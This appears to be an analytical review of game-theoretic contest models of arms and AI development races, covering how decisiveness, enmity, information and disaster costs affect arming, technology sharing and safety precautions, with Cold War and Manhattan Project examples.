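Equal rivals put a third of their resources into arms when decisiveness, m, is 0.5, half when it is 1, two thirds when it is 2 and 95% when it is 20. Each starts with resources R and ends up with R/(1 + m), but could have kept the equivalent of R if neither had armed. The result is the same in Hirshleifer's more general version, where the two states' production may be complementary.

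This model has no break at m = 2, because a state that disarms loses everything it has produced to any armed rival. Arming rises less than proportionally with m, since every unit spent on arms shrinks the prize. Raising m from 1 to 2 doubles arming in the fixed-prize model but increases it by only a third here.

An armed share of one half is far too high for any AI power in peacetime. The model produces it by assuming that all output is contested. If 95% of each state's output were secure and the states competed only for the rest, the model would give an armed share of 2.5% at m = 1 and 4.9% at m = 2. For military AI, then, the share of a country's wealth that a rival could plausibly take matters at least as much as decisiveness. The model does suit computing power in one respect, because the same chips can often run either commercial or military systems. A state can switch them to military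 use fairly quickly, but it gives up commercial revenue when it does.

### The paradox of power

In Hirshleifer's model, poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones by putting a larger share of their resources into fighting. He called this the paradox of power. It is a paradox because one might expect the richer state to outspend the poorer one and take most of the income.

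Suppose one state has 150 units of resources and the other has 100, with m = 1. The conditions for the two states are F₁ = m(1 − p)I and F₂ = mpI. Combined with the ratio form, these imply F₁ = F₂. Both states arm with 62.5 units, which is 42% of the richer state's resources and 62.5% of the poorer one's. They produce 125 units and take 62.5 each, so the richer state's initial advantage disappears. This happens because an extra unit of arms gains each state the same amount of the common income and loses it the same amount through lower output, whichever state is richer.

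The two states arm equally only if the poorer one has enough resources to match its rival. In this version, it does as long as the ratio of resources is no more than (2 + m)/m, which is 3 to 1 at m = 1, 2 to 1 at m = 2 and 1.4 to 1 at m = 5. Above that limit, the poorer state puts all its resources into arms and still has less than its rival.

Suppose one state has resources of 400 and the other has 100. The poorer state puts all 100 into arms. When decisiveness (m) is 1, the richer state puts in about 124 and receives 1.24 times the poorer state's income, far less than its fourfold advantage in resources. When m is 5, it puts in about 149 and receives 7.4 times as much income. Hirshleifer concluded that the richer side's income advantage exceeds its resource advantage only when decisiveness is high enough. With a resource ratio of 4 to 1, this happens when m is above about 3.2. If m is below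 3, it cannot happen at any resource ratio.

This qualifies Hirshleifer's argument that "success feeds on success". If forces are proportional to holdings, a leader's share grows whenever m is above 1. If states choose how much to arm, the weaker one fights harder and can prevent hegemony at higher values of m. Suppose each round's income becomes the next round's resources, and states look only one round ahead. At m = 5, a lead of 1.3 to 1 vanishes in a single round, while a lead of 4 to 1 grows to 7.4 to 1 and then to about 15 to 1. So Hirshleifer's conclusion about hegemony still holds, but how low decisiveness must be to prevent it depends on the size of the lead and on how hard the weaker side can respond. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention that economists often limit m to 1 or less for technical reasons, and within that range the paradox of power always holds.

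For AI, the paradox would mean that a country with less computing power devotes a larger share of it to military uses and comes closer to parity in military AI than in the economy as a whole. This requires that the country can convert commercial capacity into military capacity one for one and has enough capacity to matter. If the best military systems run only on chips it cannot buy, the country has already reached the limit of what it can put into arms, and a higher m favors its rival.

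### When staying unarmed is stable

The ratio form rules out both one-sided disarmament and a truce between unarmed rivals. The difference form allows both, and the truce between equal rivals is stable if m times the prize is at most 4. At that limit, with a prize of 100 and m = 0.04, a state that broke the truce and spent 50 would raise its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.88. The extra 38 percentage points are worth 38, less than the 50 spent. Such a truce needs no inspectors, because neither side would gain by cheating.

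When one side values winning at 400 and the other at 100, Hirshleifer's formulas give the following equilibria.

| m | Arming by the side with 400 at stake | Arming by the side with 100 at stake | Chance that the former wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 88 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 66 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 0 | 0.95 |

The third row is Hirshleifer's own example. The state with less at stake submits, because without arming it still has a chance of the prize worth about 6.7. If it matched its rival's 66 units, it would have an even chance of winning 100, worth 50, for a net loss of 16. The other state expects a net gain of about 307, compared with 200 if both had stayed unarmed.

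Arming in this example jumps from zero to nearly 90 soon after m passes 0.01, then declines because each unit counts for more as m rises, and the stronger side needs a smaller force to be almost sure of winning. Once m passes about 0.059, that force is so small that the weaker side would gain by building a larger one, so submission is no longer stable.

Hirshleifer left open what happens then. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that the difference-form contest always has exactly one equilibrium, and classified the equilibria as peace, submission, insurgency or war. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force while the weaker side chooses at random between no force and one larger than its opponent's. In a war, both sides choose their force sizes at random. These names describe patterns of arming, since the model has no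 separate decision to attack.

Ewerhart identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution. With AI, cheaper computing power might drive conflict by ending a truce. If a unit of force costs c instead of 1, equal rivals stay unarmed as long as mS/c is at most 4. Halving the price of computing power doubles mS/c, so a truce that was stable at the old price may collapse even though the stakes and the value of a given lead are unchanged. In the ratio form, equal rivals respond to the halved price by buying twice as much computing power, so they spend the same amount as before.

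Whether an unverified agreement to forgo military AI could last therefore depends on which form is more accurate. The difference form is plausible if a country without military AI would keep a fair chance of protecting its interests, perhaps because it has nuclear weapons or would be hard for a victor to control. If even a small AI force would be decisive against a country that had none, the ratio form fits that case better and the agreement would need enforcement.

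### Should a leader share its technology?

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, apply the guns-and-butter model to a country deciding whether to share dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Their examples include American restrictions on semiconductor technology exports to China. The technological leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Each country then divides its resources between guns and butter. With a fixed probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise, they divide their combined butter according to the ratio form with an exponent of 1.

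Better technology makes the laggard more productive at both guns and butter. Its extra butter adds to the pool the leader might share in, but both countries also arm more. Which effect is larger for the leader depends on how far behind the laggard is. The model's formulas give these results when conflict is certain (σ = 0) and the leader's productivity is 100.

| Laggard's productivity | Leader's arms | Laggard's arms | Leader's payoff |
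|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 64 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 29 | 20 | 42 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A laggard with less than one third of the leader's productivity produces only guns, so any small improvement goes entirely into arms and hurts the leader. Above one third, the laggard also produces butter, and improvements help the leader. If the leader's productivity is 100 and the laggard's is 20, the leader would lose from a small technology transfer that raised the laggard to 33.3 but gain from a full transfer that raised it to 100. The leader would refuse even a full transfer to a laggard below 12.5. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap because the leader refuses to share technology with the countries furthest behind.

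The trap grows if the laggard cannot make full use of the technology. If it could reach only 50, the leader would refuse to share with any country below about 26. A greater chance of peace shrinks the trap. At σ = 0.8, the leader would refuse a full transfer only to a laggard below about 2. The leader is always willing to share technology that improves only civilian production, but the laggard may refuse it, because becoming better at civilian production leads the laggard to arm less while the leader arms more.

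Camacho and colleagues fix the exponent at 1, so they do not examine how decisiveness affects sharing. Raising it to 2, with σ still at 0, widens the trap by moving the cutoff from 12.5 to about 36. The leader's payoff after a full transfer falls from 50 to 33, because equal rivals now put two thirds of their resources into arms. Against a laggard at 20, the leader can expect about 49 by refusing to share, so it refuses. A more decisive military technology would therefore make an AI leader less willing to share, even if the chance of conflict stayed the same.

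In the model, the leader gains from sharing only because a richer rival has more butter to take if conflict breaks out. If peace is certain, the leader is indifferent. Real exporters of chips and AI models earn revenue from their sales and may gain from trade. The model deliberately leaves out these benefits, which would favor sharing. It also leaves out two reasons to refuse, since the laggard cannot use the transfer to overtake the leader and the probability of peace does not fall as the laggard arms. Finally, the model assumes that the laggard cannot develop the technology by itself. If it could, refusing would achieve less.

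Using data from 1995 to 2018, Camacho and colleagues measure technology transfer by the number of patents that inventors from one country obtain in another, and use sanctions as a sign of conflict. Between countries in conflict, transfers from leaders to laggards were smaller when the technological gap was wider and when the laggard had less capacity to absorb technology, as the model predicts. This gives limited support to the model's mechanism, which depends on arming, because firms also have commercial reasons not to seek patents in countries that could hardly use their inventions, and sanctions can interfere with business directly. The patent counts also combine dual-use and civilian technology, although the model predicts that the laggard, not the leader, will refuse transfers of civilian technology.

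## Does a more decisive AI race lead to less safety?

The arming models include only what rivals spend. Rivals developing a dangerous technology can also compete by taking fewer precautions, which puts everyone at risk. In the main model of such races, higher decisiveness usually reduces safety, but the effect depends on how evenly matched the rivals are and what they know about each other.

### A race without luck

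That model extends the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and the best performer is certain to win.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest performance builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if a rival does, where η is enmity. A disaster gives every team 0. At the highest enmity, η = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

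A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Dropping all precautions improves performance by 1, so at μ = 3 the largest possible difference in capability is worth three times as much as dropping all precautions. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues derive the following levels of safety, with a maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2η).
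- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + η).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/η, where Δ is its lead in capability.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when η = 0.9.

| Highest possible capability, μ | No capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
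| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the winner is dangerous whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. A wider range of capabilities makes close races less common, but it reduces the chance of a race between two weak teams even more. At μ = 3, the race is therefore twice as dangerous when both capabilities are known as when each team knows only its own.

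Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.1, with η = 0.9. The leader chooses safety of 0.11 and the laggard 0.01. These choices cancel the lead, so the leader wins by the smallest possible margin and would lose if it took any more precautions. The laggard could win by giving up a little more safety, but its AI would then work safely only 1% of the time. It expects about the same payoff, 0.01, from letting the leader win, since the leader's AI works safely with probability 0.11 and a safe victory by the leader is worth 0.1 to the laggard. Neither team gains by changing its choice, and the chance of disaster is 89%.

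### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply these payoffs to two states but replace the certain victory with the difference form, using performance in place of effort. If p is state A's chance of winning, A's expected payoff is

p × s_A + (1 − p) × (1 − η) × s_B

where s_A and s_B are the two states' levels of safety. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues.

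In this model, a state that drops all its precautions gains one unit of performance, which multiplies its odds of winning by exp(m). Against an equally capable rival that keeps full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% if m is 2, and to 99.8% if m is 6.

How much safety do equal rivals choose if each knows the other's capability? Emery-Xu and colleagues give no formula for this case, but one can be derived from their payoffs. Suppose both states choose safety s. If A reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − η)s = ηs, so the gain is mηs/4 per unit. The cost is a more dangerous technology in the half of cases where A wins, or 1/2 per unit. The gain and the cost are equal when

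s = min(1, 2/(mη))

Equal rivals therefore choose complete safety when mη is at most 2. At m = 6 and η = 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. Halving either m or η raises their safety level to 0.74.

Two equally matched AI developers may take few precautions because the race is very decisive or because each has a great deal to lose if the other wins. We cannot infer which from their carelessness alone, just as we could infer only the product mS from spending in the arming model. This identification problem is one reason to vary the winner's advantage separately, as Roussel and colleagues do.

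The size of m also depends on how much safety reduces performance. If complete safety reduced performance by half a unit instead of one, equal rivals would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. Safety methods that reduce performance less would thus have the same effect as lower decisiveness, even if research were just as predictable as before. Armstrong and colleagues similarly propose favoring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

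In the model so far, only the winner's technology could cause a disaster, but in an AI race both sides might deploy dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk grows as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state bears the full loss of performance from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, the same derivation gives a safety level of 0.20 for equal rivals, instead of 0.37, at m = 6 and η = 0.9.

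### When one side is ahead

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race between unequal rivals has exactly one equilibrium, but the equilibrium has no simple formula unless m is infinite. The table gives numerical solutions of their model for η = 0.9, when both states know both capabilities.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of disaster, equal rivals | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 12% |
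| 6 | 63% | 62% | 25% |
| 20 | 89% | 86% | 24% |
| Infinite | 100% | 89% | 11% |

In this table, higher decisiveness always increases the risk for close rivals. With a lead of 0.8, the risk rises and then falls as m increases. At moderate m, the laggard still has some chance of winning and takes few precautions, while the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead. At very high m, the laggard has almost no chance, so the leader can be careful. A very decisive race can therefore be fairly safe if one side is far ahead and both know it.

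This helps explain why Emery-Xu and colleagues prove less about public information than about the other conditions. If states know no capabilities, or only their own, risk always rises with m unless the risk is zero. For example, with no information, μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, their formula gives a risk of about 5% at m = 6 and 20% when m is infinite. If all capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as m approaches zero. In their simulations of this case, risk rises sharply at first, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

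At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 behind chooses safety of 0.34, while its rival chooses 0.41. When the gap is 0.8, the state that is behind chooses 0.29 and its rival chooses 0.86. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar tendency in people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away but raised their own risk of a setback. Participants tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

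However, the evidence about falling behind is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for an effect of race position only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. The setback in the experiment also harmed only the person who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides. The competitive rules were the same throughout, so the experiment does not test the effect of decisiveness.

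### Is it safer to know a rival's capability?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the answer depends on m. In their main example, where μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is higher.

When information about capabilities is public, states that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut their precautions to get ahead. How far they cut depends strongly on m. Equal rivals choose safety of only 0.11 at m = 20 but 0.74 at m = 3. If states know only their own capabilities, they can't tell whether a race is close, and much of the risk comes from weak states that gamble in case their rival is weak too. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these states change their behavior much more slowly as m falls. Public information therefore becomes safer more quickly than private information, and is eventually the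 safer of the two.

The threshold of 6 is specific to that example. At that value, dropping all precautions would almost guarantee victory over an equally capable, fully careful rival. Even above the threshold, openness can add little danger. For the same μ and η, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49% under both conditions when m is infinite, so the difference must almost vanish again as m grows. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition for public information to be riskier in this limit that requires μ to be above 2.84, but the formulas put the cutoff at about 1.44.

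Both models also treat the race as a single choice, made after states have learned all they will learn. If rivals can watch each other over time, information also lets each hold back on condition that the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is moderate, the firms can sustain a truce in which both keep pace with safety research, as long as each would respond to a breach by racing. But if new models stay secret until they are deployed, a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and the truce fails once this delay is long enough.

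Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop development permanently but may suspect that their rival never will. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. With moderate trust, learning somewhat faster can also make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither model varies decisiveness, but both qualify the conclusion that secrecy is safer in a close race. Secrecy may remove a reason to cut corners now but make a later agreement to slow down harder to keep.

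States and firms also choose what to reveal, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future work. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. More advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

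Rewarding laboratories for reporting can increase both the number of warnings and the chance that each one accelerates the rival. In one numerical example that fits Ding's assumptions, raising the reward by 50% produces 50% more warnings and raises the chance that each one accelerates the rival from 50% to 75%. But if a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, because it warns only when the protection is worth more to it than the danger from a faster rival. Ding assumes that the rival still has a chance to catch up. News of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead.

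### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with two episodes from the Cold War. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state that believes it is weak takes more risk. They treat the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as public news of a close race. The launch led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite program, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958.

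The timing of the missile buildup does not fit this explanation well. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. In the model, a state that discovers such a large lead should compete less, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Earlier orders may explain some of the increase, but most of it came after the United States learned of its lead.

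The two episodes are also hard to tell apart. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" in the same month as the Sputnik launch, and the United States responded to both by speeding up. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat one as a case of private information with a large gap and the other as a case of public information with a small gap, but we would expect the same response if American leaders had simply been alarmed.

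Neither case contains a clear measure of safety. Building more missiles means spending more, but the model fixes each state's budget. A failed satellite launch is not a disaster for both countries. The cases show that beliefs about a rival can intensify competition, but they give little evidence about precautions and none about the effect of m.

### Did the atomic bomb race become more decisive?

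Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as evidence about decisiveness itself (m). They acknowledge that m is difficult to quantify, and infer that it had risen by 1942 from how confident scientists and officials sounded. In 1939 and 1940, scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. The United States greatly increased its spending once it was confident that it could build a bomb soon. In 1945 it went ahead with the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that such a reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a fall in safety that followed the rise in m.

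Confidence that a bomb is possible is different from confidence that the leading team will build it first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the main source for this case, describes the bomb's feasibility as one of the most important secrets of the period. Governments hesitated to commit enormous resources to a weapon that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima. News that the bomb worked gave it a reason to invest more, but the race to be first was already over.

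The arming formula can represent this difference. If both states believe that a weapon is possible with probability f, and that effort brings nothing if the weapon is impossible, each spends mfS/4. A rise in f from 0.1 to 0.9 then multiplies spending by nine without any change in m. In the safety model, f has no effect on equal rivals' precautions because it multiplies both the gain and the loss from cutting corners. Greater confidence in feasibility would therefore be enough to produce a surge in spending, such as the American one after 1942, and a fall in safety would be better evidence than higher spending that m had risen.

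The evidence for such a fall in safety is weak. Publishing research is not a safety precaution, and the nuclear scientists had other reasons for doing it. Ord writes that Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted to publish their own discoveries, while Niels Bohr opposed scientific secrecy on principle. Secrecy also began while estimates were still very uncertain. Germany started a secret nuclear project in 1939, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their calculations to the British government instead of a journal.

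The Trinity test fits the theory even less well. It took place in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender had removed the rival that American scientists feared most. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. They also report that Teller's colleagues had shown that the disaster he feared was improbable, so going ahead did not necessarily sacrifice safety.

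Scholars disagree about whether Germany was ever a close rival. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was technically and economically beyond Germany's reach, while Ord considers the threat serious even in hindsight. Later accounts need care because, according to *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), the Manhattan Project's publicity staff played up the race with Germany after Hiroshima. For the model, what the Americans believed at the time matters most. Their fear of Germany could have led them to hurry at any value of m large enough for effort to matter, and their entry into the war in December 1941 raised the stakes just as their confidence was growing.

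Officials could also be confident enough to proceed while being badly wrong about what the project required. In July 1941, a British government committee estimated that a plant able to produce ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Measuring decisiveness requires knowing how much a given advantage in staff, money or time changed a country's chance of finishing first, and the officials' statements do not contain that information.

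## What changes when only the winner's advantage grows?

The American bomb project is hard to interpret because the stakes rose just as scientists were becoming more confident. In a model, either can change while the other stays fixed. When rivals only spend on arms, a larger prize spread S has the same effect as higher decisiveness m, because spending depends on the product of S and m. A shared disaster complicates this equivalence, because each side then also weighs the gap between winning and losing against the harm a disaster would do to it.

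### A larger prize and a larger gap

Suppose a state gets 100 from winning safely, 50 if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The gap between winning and losing is 50, half the gap between winning and disaster. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that fraction is the enmity η, and equal rivals choose a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs, with m = 6.

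| Safe win | Safe loss | Disaster | η | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 56% |

Doubling all the payoffs doesn't change how dangerous the race is, although it would double spending in the fixed-prize arming model. Each state would gain twice as much by cutting corners and winning, but it would also lose twice as much in a disaster. Adding 100 to both the winner's and the loser's payoffs makes the race safe, because both states have more to lose. AI might do this if it led to medical discoveries that helped every country, whoever made them. Adding 100 to the winner's payoff alone makes the race much more dangerous.

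An estimate that AI will be worth trillions of dollars is therefore not enough to predict how reckless a race for it will be, because recklessness also depends on how much of that value the loser would get.

### Race or pause

Roussel and colleagues vary this gap separately from decisiveness. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and one, the frontrunner, may lead in capability. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe (s = 1), or races, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if that state wins (s = 0.85). The 15% is a rough figure from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, but racing improves performance by 0.15. The chance of winning follows the difference form with m = 1/σ, where σ is noise.

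If p is a state's chance of winning, s its own safety and s′ its rival's, its expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from losing control of the technology.

If two states are equally capable and only one races, the racer wins about 82% of the time when noise is σ = 0.1 (m = 10) and 68% when σ = 0.2 (m = 5). If both race, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 15%, whatever the noise or the winner's advantage, W. Both parameters still affect whether a race happens.

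Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations by which choices are stable:

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the following results for equally capable states.

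| Winner's advantage W | Noise σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

When only the winner's advantage changes, with W reduced from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control is 0.8 times the value of a safe win, instead of 1.6 times. Doubling the noise, σ, has almost the same effect on that threshold, but it gives a state much more reason to pause when its rival is racing, because it raises the pausing state's chance of winning from 18% to 32%. Reducing W leaves that chance at 18%.

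Roussel and colleagues map the outcomes for the same three pairs of values. When they discuss W, they mistakenly refer readers to two maps that differ only in σ. The maps for W = 1 and W = 0.7, both at σ = 0.1, differ only in W, and they do support the claim that a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain.

The results depend on W and C only through the fraction W/(1 + C). If payoffs are rescaled so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W/(1 + C), so the fraction is η again. For example, a race with W = 1 and C = 1 is the same as one with W = 0.5 and C = 0. A cost of disaster above 1 therefore can't explain why the model of Roussel and colleagues has outcomes that Armstrong and colleagues did not find, though Roussel and colleagues present it as one reason. Every such cost corresponds to a level of enmity that the older model already allowed,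 so the new outcomes must come from limiting each state to two choices.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing, but σ does not measure that certainty. In their formula, one of the two states always wins, whatever σ is, so the doubt that makes a pause easier is about who would win. A real chance that superintelligence is impossible would leave every threshold unchanged, just as it leaves equal rivals' precautions unchanged in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

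Even that kind of doubt can increase the danger when one state is ahead. Suppose W = 1, C = 1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.3. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. At σ = 0.1, the laggard wins 18% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 2.7%. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 raises the laggard's chance of winning to 32% and the chance of disaster to 4.8%. Reducing W to 0.7 changes neither state's choice.

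At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These answers fit both Trust and Preemption, because equal rivals in this model prefer a joint pause to a joint race in either situation. The difference is whether a company would keep its promise once the other had paused.

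### When do firms stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. While either is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

In their leading example, a firm with technology x, whose rival has technology y, earns profits at the rate

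Ae^(βx) × e^(mx) / (e^(mx) + e^(my))

The first part is a prize that starts at A and grows at rate β as the firm's own technology improves. The second part is the firm's share, given by the difference form. When the firms' technologies are equal, a small advance raises profit at a proportional rate of β + m/2, with β from the growing prize and m/2 from the share taken from the rival.

A firm gains by continuing as long as this rate is higher than the rate of disaster. If the rate of disaster starts at h and grows at rate g, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither firm goes beyond

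t = (1/g) × ln((β + m/2)/h)

They stop at once if h is already above β + m/2. The size of the prize, A, does not appear in the formula because a larger prize increases the gain from an advance and the loss from a disaster by the same factor.

Decisiveness does not cancel out when only the winner's advantage grows. With β = 0.3, h = 0.2 and g = 0.4, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the limit rises from 1.0 when m = 0 to 3.5 when m = 1, and the chance of a disaster before the firms reach it rises from 22% to 78%. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms reach the limit in these two cases, but when m is above about 1.8, they stop at different times and neither reaches it.

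This example cannot isolate the winner's advantage, because the shares are the payoffs. A higher m makes a lead matter more and also makes the firms' profits more unequal. Separating the two effects requires some income that a firm keeps even if it loses. If each firm also had a secure income equal to its current earnings from the contest, an advance would raise its total profit by only half the percentage it does now, while a disaster would still destroy everything.

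The stopping rule also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the technology remains dangerous for as long as it exists, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms respond to how fast the risk is growing as well as how high it is. A severe but constant risk does not stop them. A uniformly higher risk even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

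*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a secure stake of this kind. Each laboratory keeps its stake if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize. Laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for research, and finishing earlier improves their chance of the prize according to the difference form, with m measured per month of lead. The contest adds to a laboratory's hurry in proportion to m times the prize's share of the industry's total value.

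In Gan's main case, three laboratories compete for a prize worth three times each one's secure stake, so the prize is half of the total value. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is worth the same as one secure stake, its share of the total falls by half and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Halving m instead also gives 49%. Doubling the prize and all the stakes together would change nothing.

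These percentages illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets m so that the laboratories race at that speed.

### Would a worse disaster deter anyone?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a sufficiently costly disaster leads both states to pause. By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that when a race is already under way, the size of the disaster has no effect on when states deploy the technology.

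The technology is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability s, and otherwise both states lose D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share q of its value. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − q)sV − (1 − s)D − I

Follower: qsV − (1 − s)D

The disaster term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a state compares the two roles. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2q)sV is greater than I. The left side is the gap between what the leader and the follower would take, multiplied by the chance that the technology is safe. The size of the prize matters in this model because the cost of deployment does not grow with it.

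Suppose s = 0.8, I = 10, D = 500 and the winner takes everything. Each state prefers to lead once V is above 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", since states there deploy at an expected loss. If D doubles, states still deploy once V is above 12.5, but the technology must be worth 262.5 before the leader can expect to gain.

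Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's AI race, a state that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival's system fails.

The disaster term cancels only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately and is just as likely to do so safely, so waiting does not make disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the rival may also pause, and even a state that pauses alone may win and so avert the disaster. Fear of the disaster can therefore change the states' choices.

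The two models also give different predictions about smaller accidents. Tan expects them not to slow the race because the winner would still take everything. Roussel and colleagues think that growing concern is making a pause more plausible, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence that people worry about the risk, but not that governments fear it more than losing to a rival.

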